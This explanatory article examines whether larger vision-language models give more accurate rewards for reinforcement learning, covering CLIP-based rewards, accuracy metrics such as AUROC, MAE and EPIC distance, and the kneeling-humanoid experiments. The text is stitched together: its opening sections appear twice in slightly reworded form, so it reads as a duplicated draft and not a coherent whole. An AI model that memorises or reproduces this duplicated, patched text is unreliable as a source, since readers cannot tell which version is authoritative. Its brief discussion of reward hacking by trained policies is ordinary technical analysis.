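# Do larger vision-language models give more accurate rewards?

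## How a vision-language model gives a reward, and how its accuracy is measured

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a machine by trial and error. An agent, which may be a robot arm or a program steering a simulated body, acts in some environment and receives a number in return, the reward. The rule by which it chooses its actions is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network, and training changes the policy step by step so that the total reward goes up. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, write the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected value of

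$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes early reward count for more than late reward.

A policy trained this way can only be as good as its reward. In a game, the score can serve as the reward, but most useful tasks have no score, so somebody has to write a formula for success or watch the agent and label what it did. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that is supposed to build a house in a simulated world. The simulator holds every state variable, but it is hard to write code that decides from those variables whether the result is a house.

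A vision-language model takes in both images and text. To use one as a reward model, a researcher gives it a picture of the agent at work and a sentence describing the task, then uses the score it produces as the reward. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid to kneel this way in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, and Baumli and colleagues trained agents in a simulated home called Playhouse. Both groups reported that larger models gave more accurate rewards and better agents. What can be concluded from this finding depends on how the score is obtained from the model, how accuracy is measured, and what "larger" refers to.

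### Getting a number out of the model

The simplest method uses CLIP, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into vectors in the same space. Training on 400 million images with their captions moved the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. Models with this design are called CLIP-style models.

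If $\mathbf{g}$ is the vector for the task description and $\mathbf{x}(s)$ the vector for a picture of state $s$, the reward in Rocamonde and colleagues' basic method is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$R(s)=\frac{\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x}(s)}{\|\mathbf{g}\|\,\|\mathbf{x}(s)\|}.$$

The description can be as short as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and its vector only has to be computed once. The agent's steps are stored without rewards, the image encoder processes them in batches, and the learning algorithm then uses the cosines like any other reward. The model is used zero-shot, meaning as released, without further training on the task.

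A cosine also picks up a good deal that has nothing to do with kneeling, such as the background. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore add an optional correction, goal-baseline regularisation. It needs a second caption for the neutral state ("a humanoid robot"), and it shifts the image vector towards the line $L$ that runs through the two caption vectors. With all vectors scaled to length 1,

$$R_{\text{reg}}(s)=1-\tfrac12\big\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{x}(s)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{x}(s)-\mathbf{g}\big\|^2 .$$

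At $\alpha=0$ this is the plain cosine again. Setting $\alpha=1$ keeps only the part of the image vector along the line, which removes most of the clutter and perhaps some useful information.

Baumli and colleagues deal with the same problem by making captions compete. They take the goal $l$ together with a set of other goals $l'$ from the same environment, and pass the similarities through a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities adding up to 1:

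$$p(l)=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{g}_l/\tau)}{\sum_{l'}\exp(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{g}_{l'}/\tau)},\qquad r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p(l)>\beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The sum includes the goal itself. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probability, and $\beta$ is the threshold for giving a reward. As an invented example, suppose $\tau$ is 0.01 and the right caption's similarity is 0.02 higher than that of each of two rival captions. Its probability is then about 0.79, so it earns a reward at a threshold of 0.5. If the lead were only 0.004, the probability would be about 0.43 and there would be no reward. Anything in the picture that raises all three similarities equally cancels out.

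The drawback is that the reward now depends on which rival goals are used. Baumli and colleagues choose them from goals they know to be achievable in the environment, and keep them fixed during training. Their episodes also end as soon as the reward is 1, so a single false positive ends an episode with the full reward.

Generative vision-language models take images and text as input and produce text, so researchers can prompt them for a score directly. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, prompt a model for the percentage of the task that is complete in each of 30 frames from a video. When the frames were in order, the models they tried tended to return steadily rising numbers whatever the video contained. The researchers therefore shuffle all the frames except the first, which they keep in place as an anchor because many videos look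 equally plausible backwards. Lee and colleagues instead prompt for one score from 1 to 5 for a whole episode.

In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) get a reward without having the model write a number. Their prompt states that the video shows a robot completing the task, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to "True" as the next word. They suspect that open models often interpret the video well enough but have trouble producing the number.

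The remaining option is to fine-tune a released model, which means training it further for the purpose. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 45,000 scored robot episodes, leaving the part that processes images unchanged. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds outputs to a model from the same family for progress at each frame, success at each frame, and which of two videos shows the better attempt. The model assigns a probability to each of ten bins between 0 and 1, and the progress figure is the probability-weighted average of the bins. The model in *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) has 27 billion parameters. It reads ten frames, plus the last frame from any extra cameras, and returns only the probability that the robot succeeded.

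### Scoring the scorer

Checking any of these rewards requires a ground truth, which is a measure of success, taken from a simulator or from human labels, that the reward should match. The traditional test is to train a policy on the reward and measure how well the policy performs. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) objects that this takes a lot of computation and that a good reward will look bad if the learning algorithm fails to optimise it. The test can also miss errors in the reward. If a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent still goes to A, and the mistake goes unnoticed until A is unreachable and the agent chooses C over B. These problems are a reason to compare the reward's scores directly with the ground truth on a fixed set of states or episodes. From here on, "reward accuracy"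 means the result of that comparison.

The accuracy of a yes-or-no reward can be measured by precision, the share of episodes labeled successful that really are, and recall, the share of real successes that the model labels successful. If 20 of 100 episodes succeed and the model labels 25 as successes, 15 of them correctly, precision is 0.6 and recall is 0.75. When precision is low, many of the rewards given in training are for failures, and when recall is low, many successes go unrewarded. Raising the threshold $\beta$ usually raises precision and lowers recall, so Baumli and colleagues compare precision-recall curves over a range of thresholds.

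Plain accuracy is a poor substitute because a model that always answers "failure" is right in 80% of the same 100 episodes. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), a benchmark of 2,197 robot attempts, therefore reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model labels correctly. A model that always answers "failure" gets a balanced accuracy of 50%.

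AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on choosing a single threshold. The curve plots the share of successes that score above a threshold against the share of failures that do, as the threshold moves from high to low. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives the proof. Each step to the right along the curve adds one failure, and the height at that point is the share of successes that score above that failure. The area is the average of those heights.

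A model can rank episodes well, and so have a high AUROC, even if its scores are too high or too low. On 459 episodes from labs and robots outside its robot-specific training data, Chen's RoboJev had an AUROC of 0.890 but a balanced accuracy of only 78.2% at a threshold of 0.5. Its calibration error, the typical gap between predicted probability and actual success rate, was 0.148, compared with 0.032 on held-out runs of a robot it had trained on. Such errors can matter even when the ranking is good, because a learning algorithm uses the scores themselves.

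For graded scores the usual measure is mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between the predicted score $\hat r_i$ and the true score $r_i$ over $N$ episodes:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat r_i-r_i| .$$

RoboRewardBench, a benchmark built by Lee and colleagues, uses a scale on which 1 is no success, 2 minimal progress, 3 partial completion, 4 near completion and 5 perfect completion. Accuracy is measured by mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the model's score and the true score, so lower is better. If the true scores were spread evenly over the five levels, answering 3 every time would give an MAE of 1.2 and answering at random would give 1.6, so an MAE of 1 would be only slightly better than always answering 3. A model that is off by one level on every episode has an MAE of 1, and so does a model that scores three episodes in four correctly but gives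 the fourth a 5 when it should get a 1. I expect few people would want to use the second model as a reward.

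## How a vision-language model gives a reward, and how its accuracy is measured

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a machine by trial and error. An agent, which may be a robot arm or a program steering a simulated body, acts in some environment and receives a number in return, the reward. The rule by which it chooses its actions is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network, and training changes the policy step by step so that the total reward goes up. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, write the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected value of

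$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes early reward count for more than late reward.

A policy trained this way can only be as good as its reward. In a game, the score can serve as the reward, but most useful tasks have no score, so somebody has to write a formula for success or watch the agent and label what it did. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that should build a house in a simulated world. The simulator holds every state variable, but it is hard to write code that determines from those variables whether the result is a house.

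A vision-language model takes in both images and text. To use one as a reward model, a researcher gives it a picture of the agent at work and a sentence describing the task, then uses the score it produces as the reward. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid to kneel this way, and Baumli and colleagues trained agents in a simulated home called Playhouse. Both groups reported that larger models gave more accurate rewards and better agents. What we can conclude from this finding depends on how the model produces the score, how accuracy is measured, and what "larger" refers to.

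### Getting a number out of the model

The simplest method uses CLIP, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which turn their inputs into vectors in the same space. Training on 400 million captioned images moved the vectors of matching images and captions closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. Models with this design are called CLIP-style models.

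If $\mathbf{g}$ is the vector for the task description and $\mathbf{x}(s)$ the vector for a picture of state $s$, the reward in Rocamonde and colleagues' basic method is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$R(s)=\frac{\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x}(s)}{\|\mathbf{g}\|\,\|\mathbf{x}(s)\|}.$$

The description can be as short as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and its vector only has to be computed once. The agent's steps are first stored without rewards. The image encoder then processes them in batches, and the learning algorithm uses the cosine between each image's vector and the description's vector as the reward. The model is used zero-shot, meaning without further training on the task.

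A cosine also picks up a good deal that has nothing to do with kneeling, such as the background. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore add an optional correction, goal-baseline regularisation. It needs a second caption for the neutral state ("a humanoid robot"), and it shifts the image vector towards the line $L$ that runs through the two caption vectors. With all vectors scaled to length 1,

$$R_{\text{reg}}(s)=1-\tfrac12\big\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{x}(s)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{x}(s)-\mathbf{g}\big\|^2 .$$

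The reward is the plain cosine similarity when $\alpha=0$. Setting $\alpha=1$ keeps only the part of the image vector that lies along the line, which removes the clutter and perhaps some useful information.

Baumli and colleagues make captions compete instead. They take the goal $l$ together with a set of other goals from the same environment, and pass the similarities through a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities adding up to 1:

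$$p(l)=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{g}_l/\tau)}{\sum_{l'}\exp(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{g}_{l'}/\tau)},\qquad r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p(l)>\beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The sum runs over all the goals in the set, including $l$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity affect the probability, and $\beta$ is a threshold. In an invented example, $\tau$ is 0.01 and the right caption's similarity is 0.02 higher than that of each of two rivals. Its probability is then about 0.79. If the lead is only 0.004, the probability drops to about 0.43, so a threshold of 0.5 gives a reward in the first case but not the second. Anything in the picture that raises all three similarities equally leaves the probability unchanged.

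The drawback is that the reward now depends on which rival goals are chosen. Baumli and colleagues draw theirs from goals known to be achievable in the environment, and keep them fixed during training. Their episodes also end as soon as the reward is 1, so a single false positive ends an episode with the full reward.

Generative vision-language models read images and text and answer in text, so researchers can ask them directly for a score. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) ask a model what percentage of the task is complete in each of 30 frames from a video. When the frames are in order, models tend to return steadily rising percentages whatever the video contains, so the researchers shuffle all but the first frame. They leave that one in place as an anchor because many videos look equally plausible backwards. Lee and colleagues ask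 for one score from 1 to 5 for a whole episode.

In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) calculate the reward from a next-word probability instead of asking the model to write a number. Their prompt states that the video shows a robot completing the task, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to "True" as the next word. They suspect that open models often process the video well enough but make errors when writing the number.

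The remaining option is fine-tuning, which means training a released model further, in this case to give rewards. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open family of generative models, on about 45,000 scored robot episodes, leaving the part that processes images unchanged. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds three outputs to a model from the same family: progress at each frame, success at each frame, and which of two videos shows the better attempt. The 27-billion-parameter model in *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reads ten frames, plus the last frame from any extra cameras, and returns only the probability that the robot succeeded.

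### Scoring the scorer

Checking any of these rewards requires a ground truth, which is a measure of success, taken from a simulator or from human labels, that the reward should match. The traditional test is to train a policy on the reward and measure how well the policy performs. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) object that this takes a lot of computation and can't separate a bad reward from a learning algorithm that failed to optimise a good one. The test can also miss errors in the reward. If a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent still goes to A, and the mistake stays hidden until A becomes unreachable. These problems are a reason to compare the reward's scores directly with the ground truth on a fixed set of states or episodes. From here on, "reward accuracy" means the result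 of that comparison.

For a yes-or-no reward, the natural measures are precision, the share of the model's "success" labels that are correct, and recall, the share of real successes that the model labels as successes. Say 20 of 100 episodes succeed and the model labels 25 as successes, of which 15 are real. Precision is 0.6 and recall is 0.75. In training, low precision means that many of the rewards go to failures, and low recall means that many successes get no reward. Raising the threshold $\beta$ usually raises precision and lowers recall, so Baumli and colleagues vary it and compare precision-recall curves.

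Plain accuracy is a poor substitute, because a model that always answers "failure" is right in 80% of the same 100 episodes. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), a benchmark of 2,197 robot attempts, therefore reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. A model that always answers "failure" scores 50% on this measure.

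AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of successes above the threshold against the share of failures above it, as the threshold moves from high to low. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives the proof. Each step to the right along the curve adds one failure, and the height there is the share of successes that score above that failure. The area is the average of those heights.

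A model can have a high AUROC even if its scores are too high or too low. On 459 episodes from labs and robots outside its robot-specific training data, Chen's RoboJev had a respectable AUROC of 0.890, but its balanced accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was only 78.2%. Its calibration error, the typical gap between predicted probability and actual success rate, was 0.148, compared with 0.032 on held-out runs of a robot that did appear in training. These errors can matter even when the ranking is good, because a learning algorithm uses the scores themselves.

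For graded scores the usual measure is mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between the predicted score $\hat r_i$ and the true score $r_i$ over $N$ episodes:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat r_i-r_i| .$$

RoboRewardBench, a benchmark built by Lee and colleagues, uses a scale on which 1 is no success, 2 minimal progress, 3 partial completion, 4 near completion and 5 perfect completion. A lower mean absolute error (MAE) is better. If the true scores were spread evenly over the five levels, answering 3 every time would give an MAE of 1.2, and random answers would give 1.6, so an MAE of 1 is not much of an achievement. Models with the same MAE can also make very different errors. A model that is off by one level on every episode has an MAE of 1, and so does a model that is exactly right on three episodes out of four and gives a 5 to a complete failure on the fourth. Occasionally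 giving a 5 to a complete failure is probably the worse fault in a reward.

Value-order correlation (VOC), which Ma and colleagues introduced, needs no labels at all. In a video of an expert doing a task, later frames should lie closer to completion. So one takes the predicted progress values $v_1,\dots,v_T$ and computes their rank correlation with the order of the frames:

$$\text{VOC}=\text{rank-correlation}\big((v_1,\dots,v_T),\,(1,\dots,T)\big).$$

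A value of 1 means perfect order, 0 means chance and −1 means exactly reversed order. Because only order counts, predictions of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 per cent for a completed task score a perfect 1. A model could also ignore the instruction and still do well by detecting which frames come late. Chen and colleagues warn about this and separately test whether the score drops when they give the model the wrong instruction. Budzianowski, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025), whose *OpenGVL* benchmark is built on VOC, also call a high score necessary but not sufficient. A low score is ambiguous too, because a clumsy demonstration or a badly placed camera also lowers it.

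Which of two models is more accurate can depend on the measure. Chen and colleagues compared two sizes of Qwen3-VL on a large collection of robot videos. The 32-billion-parameter model put frames in slightly better order than the 8-billion-parameter model (VOC 0.890 against 0.874), but its estimates of progress, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a larger average error (0.191 against 0.163).

### EPIC distance

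The humanoid experiments use a more theoretically grounded measure. Two different reward functions can have the same best policy. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does potential shaping, which adds a term of the form $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any bounded function of the state. In the discounted sum over an episode, these terms cancel in pairs until only the value at the starting state remains, and the policy doesn't affect that value.

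Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, to disregard both kinds of difference. It works in two stages. The reward $R(s,a,s')$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and landing in $s'$ first goes into a standard form,

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are random states and actions. This strips out the shaping. The second stage takes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over some chosen set of transitions, and turns it into a distance:

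$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}} .$$

The result ranges from 0, for rewards that differ only in shaping and scale, to 1, for exact opposites. Unrelated rewards score about 0.71, so a sensible reward model should never score higher than that.

For a task where each state either is the goal or isn't, the first stage does almost nothing. The reward then depends only on the state reached, $R(s')$. Write $m$ for its average over random states. The three terms in the expectation become $\gamma m - m - \gamma m = -m$, so standardising just subtracts a constant, and a correlation takes no notice of constants. As Rocamonde and colleagues show, the EPIC distance is therefore $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$ with $\rho$ the plain correlation between the model's score and a label of 1 for goal states and 0 for the rest. They also work out what that correlation is. If a share $p$ of the states are goals,

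$$\rho=\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma}\times(\text{mean score of goals}-\text{mean score of non-goals}),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the model's scores over all states.

In the following hypothetical example, half the states are goals, so $\sqrt{p(1-p)}=0.5$, and the scores have an overall standard deviation of 0.02.

| Mean gap between goals and non-goals | Correlation | EPIC distance |
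|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

With a gap of 0.02, the correlation is 0.5 × 0.02 / 0.02 = 0.5, and the distance is the square root of 0.25, or 0.5. If the gap shrinks to 0.004, the correlation falls to 0.1 and the distance rises to about 0.67, which is barely better than noise. A modest difference between two EPIC distances can therefore reflect a large difference in how well the models separate success from failure. The distance also depends on the proportion of states that are goals. If only a tenth were goals, with the gap and the standard deviation both still at 0.02, the distance would be about 0.59 instead of 0.5, so distances from different image sets are hard to compare.

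Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss from training a policy on the wrong reward is at most the EPIC distance between that reward and the true one, multiplied by $16K/(1-\gamma)$ and by the size of the true reward. $K$ grows when the test set under-represents the states that the best policies visit. At $\gamma=0.95$, the value in the humanoid experiments, the multiplier is at least 320 before counting the size of the reward, while the discounted total of a reward of 0 or 1 per step cannot exceed 20. At the distances in the table's middle rows, the bound is therefore larger than any possible loss.

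*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) makes a different criticism, that the standardising stage evaluates a learned reward on transitions unlike those in its training data, where its values are unreliable. This is mostly not a problem for goal-or-not tasks, because the reward depends only on an image of a state, so the stage only subtracts an average.

A correlation is still an average over the test set. Rocamonde and colleagues write that the quality of the resulting policy depends entirely on this correlation, but that seems too strong. Suppose that, in a set of a thousand images, the highest score goes to one odd pose that isn't the goal. That image hardly changes the correlation, but a policy that finds the pose will hold it.

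### What "larger" can mean

"Larger" most commonly means having more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Baumli and colleagues' models ranged from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The count is harder to interpret for generative models, because they consist of a vision encoder feeding a much bigger language model. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes an image encoder of about 300 million parameters for the 2- and 4-billion models and one of about 400 million by default for the larger models, which go up to 235 billion. Nearly all of the growth is in the language model. If a reward is wrong because the model cannot detect whether a gripper touches a peg, it isn't obvious that a larger language model will help.

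A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters at a time. A router sends each token (a word fragment or image patch) to a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts, and the parameters used for that token are called active. The largest Qwen3-VL has 235 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active. *Theia* (2026), an image-captioning study, used a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters alongside an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model from the same family. The 35-billion model runs 9 of its 256 experts per token, so it has almost nine times as many parameters as the ordinary model but fewer active ones, about 3 billion. Budzianowski and colleagues also report results for a mixture-of-experts model, Kimi-VL, which has 16 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active.

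Models also differ in how much data they saw in training and how much computation the training used. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) varied data, computation and model size separately for CLIP-style models, and found that each could limit the gains from the others. For the smaller models, going from 400 million to 2 billion distinct image-text pairs didn't improve performance, or made it worse, unless training also ran for longer.

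The content of the training data also affects accuracy. OpenAI's original CLIP and another model with the same architecture and size, but different training data, classified images about equally well on the standard ImageNet test (75.5% and 75.2%). At finding the right image for a caption, however, OpenAI's model scored 61.1 and the other scored 71.1. When models come from different sources, an apparent effect of size may therefore be due to differences in their training data.

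Finally, people often say "larger" when they mean newer, but comparing a newer, larger model with an older one reveals little about the effect of size. Between Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, for example, the developers changed the training data, how the model encodes position and time in a video, and how image features enter the language model. Among released models, the best evidence comes from same-family comparisons, which use models of different sizes from one developer and generation. In FailBench, Navasardyan and colleagues found balanced accuracies of 0.53, 0.65 and 0.69 for Qwen3-VL at 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Even here, the 8-billion model has a larger image encoder as well as a larger language model, so its higher accuracy may not come from the language model alone.

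### The argument in five premises

The argument for relying on scale has five premises, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for the whole argument.

1. Larger models are more accurate. On a fixed set of states or episodes, their scores lie closer to the ground truth.

2. Size is the cause. The improvement comes from the added parameters or compute, and would not have come just as well from different training data, a newer design or another way of reading out the score.

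3. Accuracy gives better policies. An agent trained on the more accurate reward does better by the ground truth, which requires that the errors left in the reward be ones that training can tolerate.

4. The remaining failures will yield to scale. Rocamonde and colleagues say they expect larger and more capable models to overcome most of the limitations they met. For that to be right, the failures must come from a shortage of capability, and not from a vague task description or from a camera that doesn't show what matters.

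5. Accuracy survives optimisation. A policy in training doesn't stay on the test set. It moves towards whatever scores highest, and it may earn reward through the model's errors without doing the task, which is reward hacking. The usual sign is overoptimisation, the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while the ground truth stalls or falls. Baumli and colleagues saw no such divergence within their training budget, and Rocamonde and colleagues left the question to future work.

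## Larger CLIP models: the two original experiments

The two 2023 papers behind the claim that larger models give better rewards both used CLIP-style models. Rocamonde and colleagues, who reported the more striking result, tried four CLIP models as the reward for a simulated humanoid learning to kneel, and only the largest one worked.

### The kneeling humanoid

The humanoid is a standard body in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Its usual task is standing up, for which the simulator has a reward based on the height of the body's centre of mass. No such formula exists for kneeling, so the whole reward came from CLIP. Soft actor-critic, a common learning algorithm for continuous movement, trained each policy for 10 million steps in episodes of 100 steps. One of the authors then watched the trained humanoid and counted an episode as a success if the humanoid knelt for at least half of it, with both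 knees on the floor and without losing its balance.

| Model | Image encoder | Training images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | convolutional network | OpenAI's private collection | 0% |
| ViT-L-14 | vision transformer | LAION, a public collection | 0% |
| ViT-H-14 | vision transformer | LAION | 0% |
| ViT-bigG-14 | vision transformer | LAION | 100% |

The table lists the models from smallest to largest. In the last three names, the letters give the size, and 14 is the width in pixels of the square patches the encoder cuts an image into.

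Rocamonde and colleagues also measured reward accuracy directly. They labelled a set of images as kneeling or not kneeling and calculated the EPIC distance between each model's scores and the labels. The distance fell steadily as the models grew, roughly linearly with the logarithm of scale. Histograms of the scores show that the average for kneeling images also rose further above the average for the others. The success rate, however, stayed at zero for three models and then jumped to 100%, so nobody could have predicted from the EPIC distances where the jump would come.

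### How the reward formula changes the size effect

The comparison also covers goal-baseline regularisation, the correction that uses a second, neutral caption ("a humanoid robot"). Rearranging its formula shows what it does. Take the distance between the image vector and the goal caption's vector, and split it into a part $d_\parallel$ along the line through the two captions and a part $d_\perp$ at right angles to that line. The reward is then

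$$R_{\text{reg}}(s)=1-\tfrac12\Big(d_\parallel^2+(1-\alpha)^2\,d_\perp^2\Big).$$

Movement along the line corresponds to the change from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling", which is what the reward should track. The colour of the floor and most other irrelevant image features end up in $d_\perp$. At $\alpha=0.5$, $d_\perp$ counts a quarter as much as in the plain cosine. Most intermediate values of $\alpha$ did better than 0 or 1.

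The correction lowered the EPIC distance for models of every size, most of all for the small ones. Rocamonde and colleagues don't explain why. I suspect that a small model's score contains more irrelevant information to remove, while the projection removes more useful detail from a large model's score. The results on the poses that even the largest model failed to teach fit this reading, since mild regularisation made no visible difference there and stronger regularisation did harm.

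The plot of accuracy against scale uses $\alpha=0$, so it shows the models without the correction. If the correction helps small models more, the gap between small and large models is wider in this plot than it would be with the correction, and part of the small models' disadvantage is noise that a second caption would have removed. It is unknown whether the policies would have benefited too, because there is only one success rate per model and no breakdown by $\alpha$.

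### What the success rates rest on

For their main results, Rocamonde and colleagues trained four policies per task from different random starting points (seeds), picked the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward, and rated 100 episodes from it. The size comparison used two seeds and apparently the same procedure. If so, the 100% success rate means that one policy kneels reliably, not that training on the largest model's reward reliably produces such a policy.

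The smaller models' zeros are weak evidence for the same reason. Suppose each smaller model's reward produced a kneeling policy in 30% of training runs. The chance that both of a model's runs fail would still be 49%. The chance that both runs fail for all three models would be about 12%, which is unlikely but not absurd.

An author did the rating, but this is probably a minor problem here. Although Rocamonde and colleagues call their protocol very basic and possibly biased, kneeling is easy to recognise, and bias is unlikely to explain a difference between 0% and 100%. They have also put videos of all four agents online, so anyone can check the ratings.

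The training settings are a bigger worry. The researchers tuned them in preliminary runs on the kneeling task and then kept them for all the humanoid experiments. They don't report which CLIP model supplied the reward in the preliminary runs. If it was the largest, the smaller models were tested with settings chosen for a different reward, which may explain some of their failures.

The look of the simulation also matters. With MuJoCo's original colours and camera, the success rate for kneeling was 36%. More realistic colours raised it to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. These figures are presumably for the largest model, since no other model ever succeeded. How large a CLIP model must be to teach kneeling therefore depends on how the scene is drawn, and a smaller model might succeed in a scene that suited it better.

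The paper's introduction claims that only the largest model can teach all four pictured poses (kneeling, the lotus position, the splits and standing with raised arms). The experiment doesn't fully support this, because it compares model sizes only on kneeling. The other poses may well follow the same pattern, but a smaller model could plausibly teach raised arms, since they change the humanoid's outline a good deal.

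### Labels from the largest model's own run

The images used to compute the EPIC distances all came from a single training run, the one that earned the highest reward from the largest model. Rocamonde and colleagues recorded episodes from every checkpoint saved during that run, then pooled and labelled the images. Checkpoints were saved every 128,000 steps, so the images cover about 78 stages of training. This is a sensible way to collect both kneeling and other poses, but the resulting mixture isn't neutral between the four models.

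The comparison favours the largest model in one respect. The images come from a successful run, in which that model's score rose as the humanoid learned to kneel, so high scores and "kneeling" labels were almost bound to go together. If the score had risen for some other pose instead, the run would have been useless as a source of kneeling images.

There is also a bias in the opposite direction, which favours the smaller models. Training pushes a policy towards states that its reward overrates, so the largest model's run should contain disproportionately many of that model's mistakes. It contains the smaller models' mistakes only by chance. Suppose ViT-H-14 wrongly gives its highest score to a deep crouch. A policy trained on it would learn to crouch. But if the humanoid never crouched like that in the largest model's run, the labelled set has no such image, and the EPIC distance makes ViT-H-14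 look more accurate than it is.

I suspect that the set makes all four models look more accurate than they are, the largest because its run had already succeeded and the others because their worst errors are missing. It is hard to tell how this affects the slope of the trend. A simple fix would be to label a pool of images from runs on all four rewards and recalculate the distances. The runs already exist, so this would require some labelling but no further training.

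### Size, data or training compute

RN50 and ViT-L-14 differ in size, architecture and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. The three vision transformers are a fairer comparison because they share a basic design, patch size and data source. But with only three models, the expected order would appear one time in six even if size had no effect.

Even among these three, "size" is ambiguous. The text describes the EPIC distance as close to log-linear in the size of the CLIP model, but the plot's caption gives the horizontal axis as training compute. A model's training compute depends on both its size and the number of examples it processes, and the second factor can matter as much as the first. Cherti and colleagues, whose project produced the LAION-trained models, measured 78.0% accuracy on ImageNet for ViT-H-14 after 34 billion training examples, counting repeats.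 From their fitted curves, they predicted 79.1% for the next size up, ViT-g-14, with the same amount of training, and 79.7% for ViT-H-14 with twice the training.

Their curves also show what one should have expected before anybody trained a humanoid. Error falls as a power of training compute,

$$E=\beta C^{\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the compute and this $\alpha$ is a negative exponent, unrelated to the regularisation strength. For the LAION models on ImageNet the exponent is −0.11, so ten times the compute removes about 22% of the errors. For OpenAI's models it is −0.16, or about 31%. On finding the right image for a caption the order reverses. There, ten times the compute removes about 17% of the errors for the LAION models and 11% for OpenAI's, on a standard set of captioned photographs. Cherti and colleagues suspect that the training data is responsible.

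These laws therefore suggest that EPIC distance should improve smoothly, which makes Rocamonde and colleagues' trend more believable than four data points alone would. The laws don't give the rate of improvement for judging a simulated robot's poses, because the rate varies with the task and the data. They also describe the best model at each level of compute, with the image and text encoders growing together. A model that grows in only one part may not improve, and *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports such a case.

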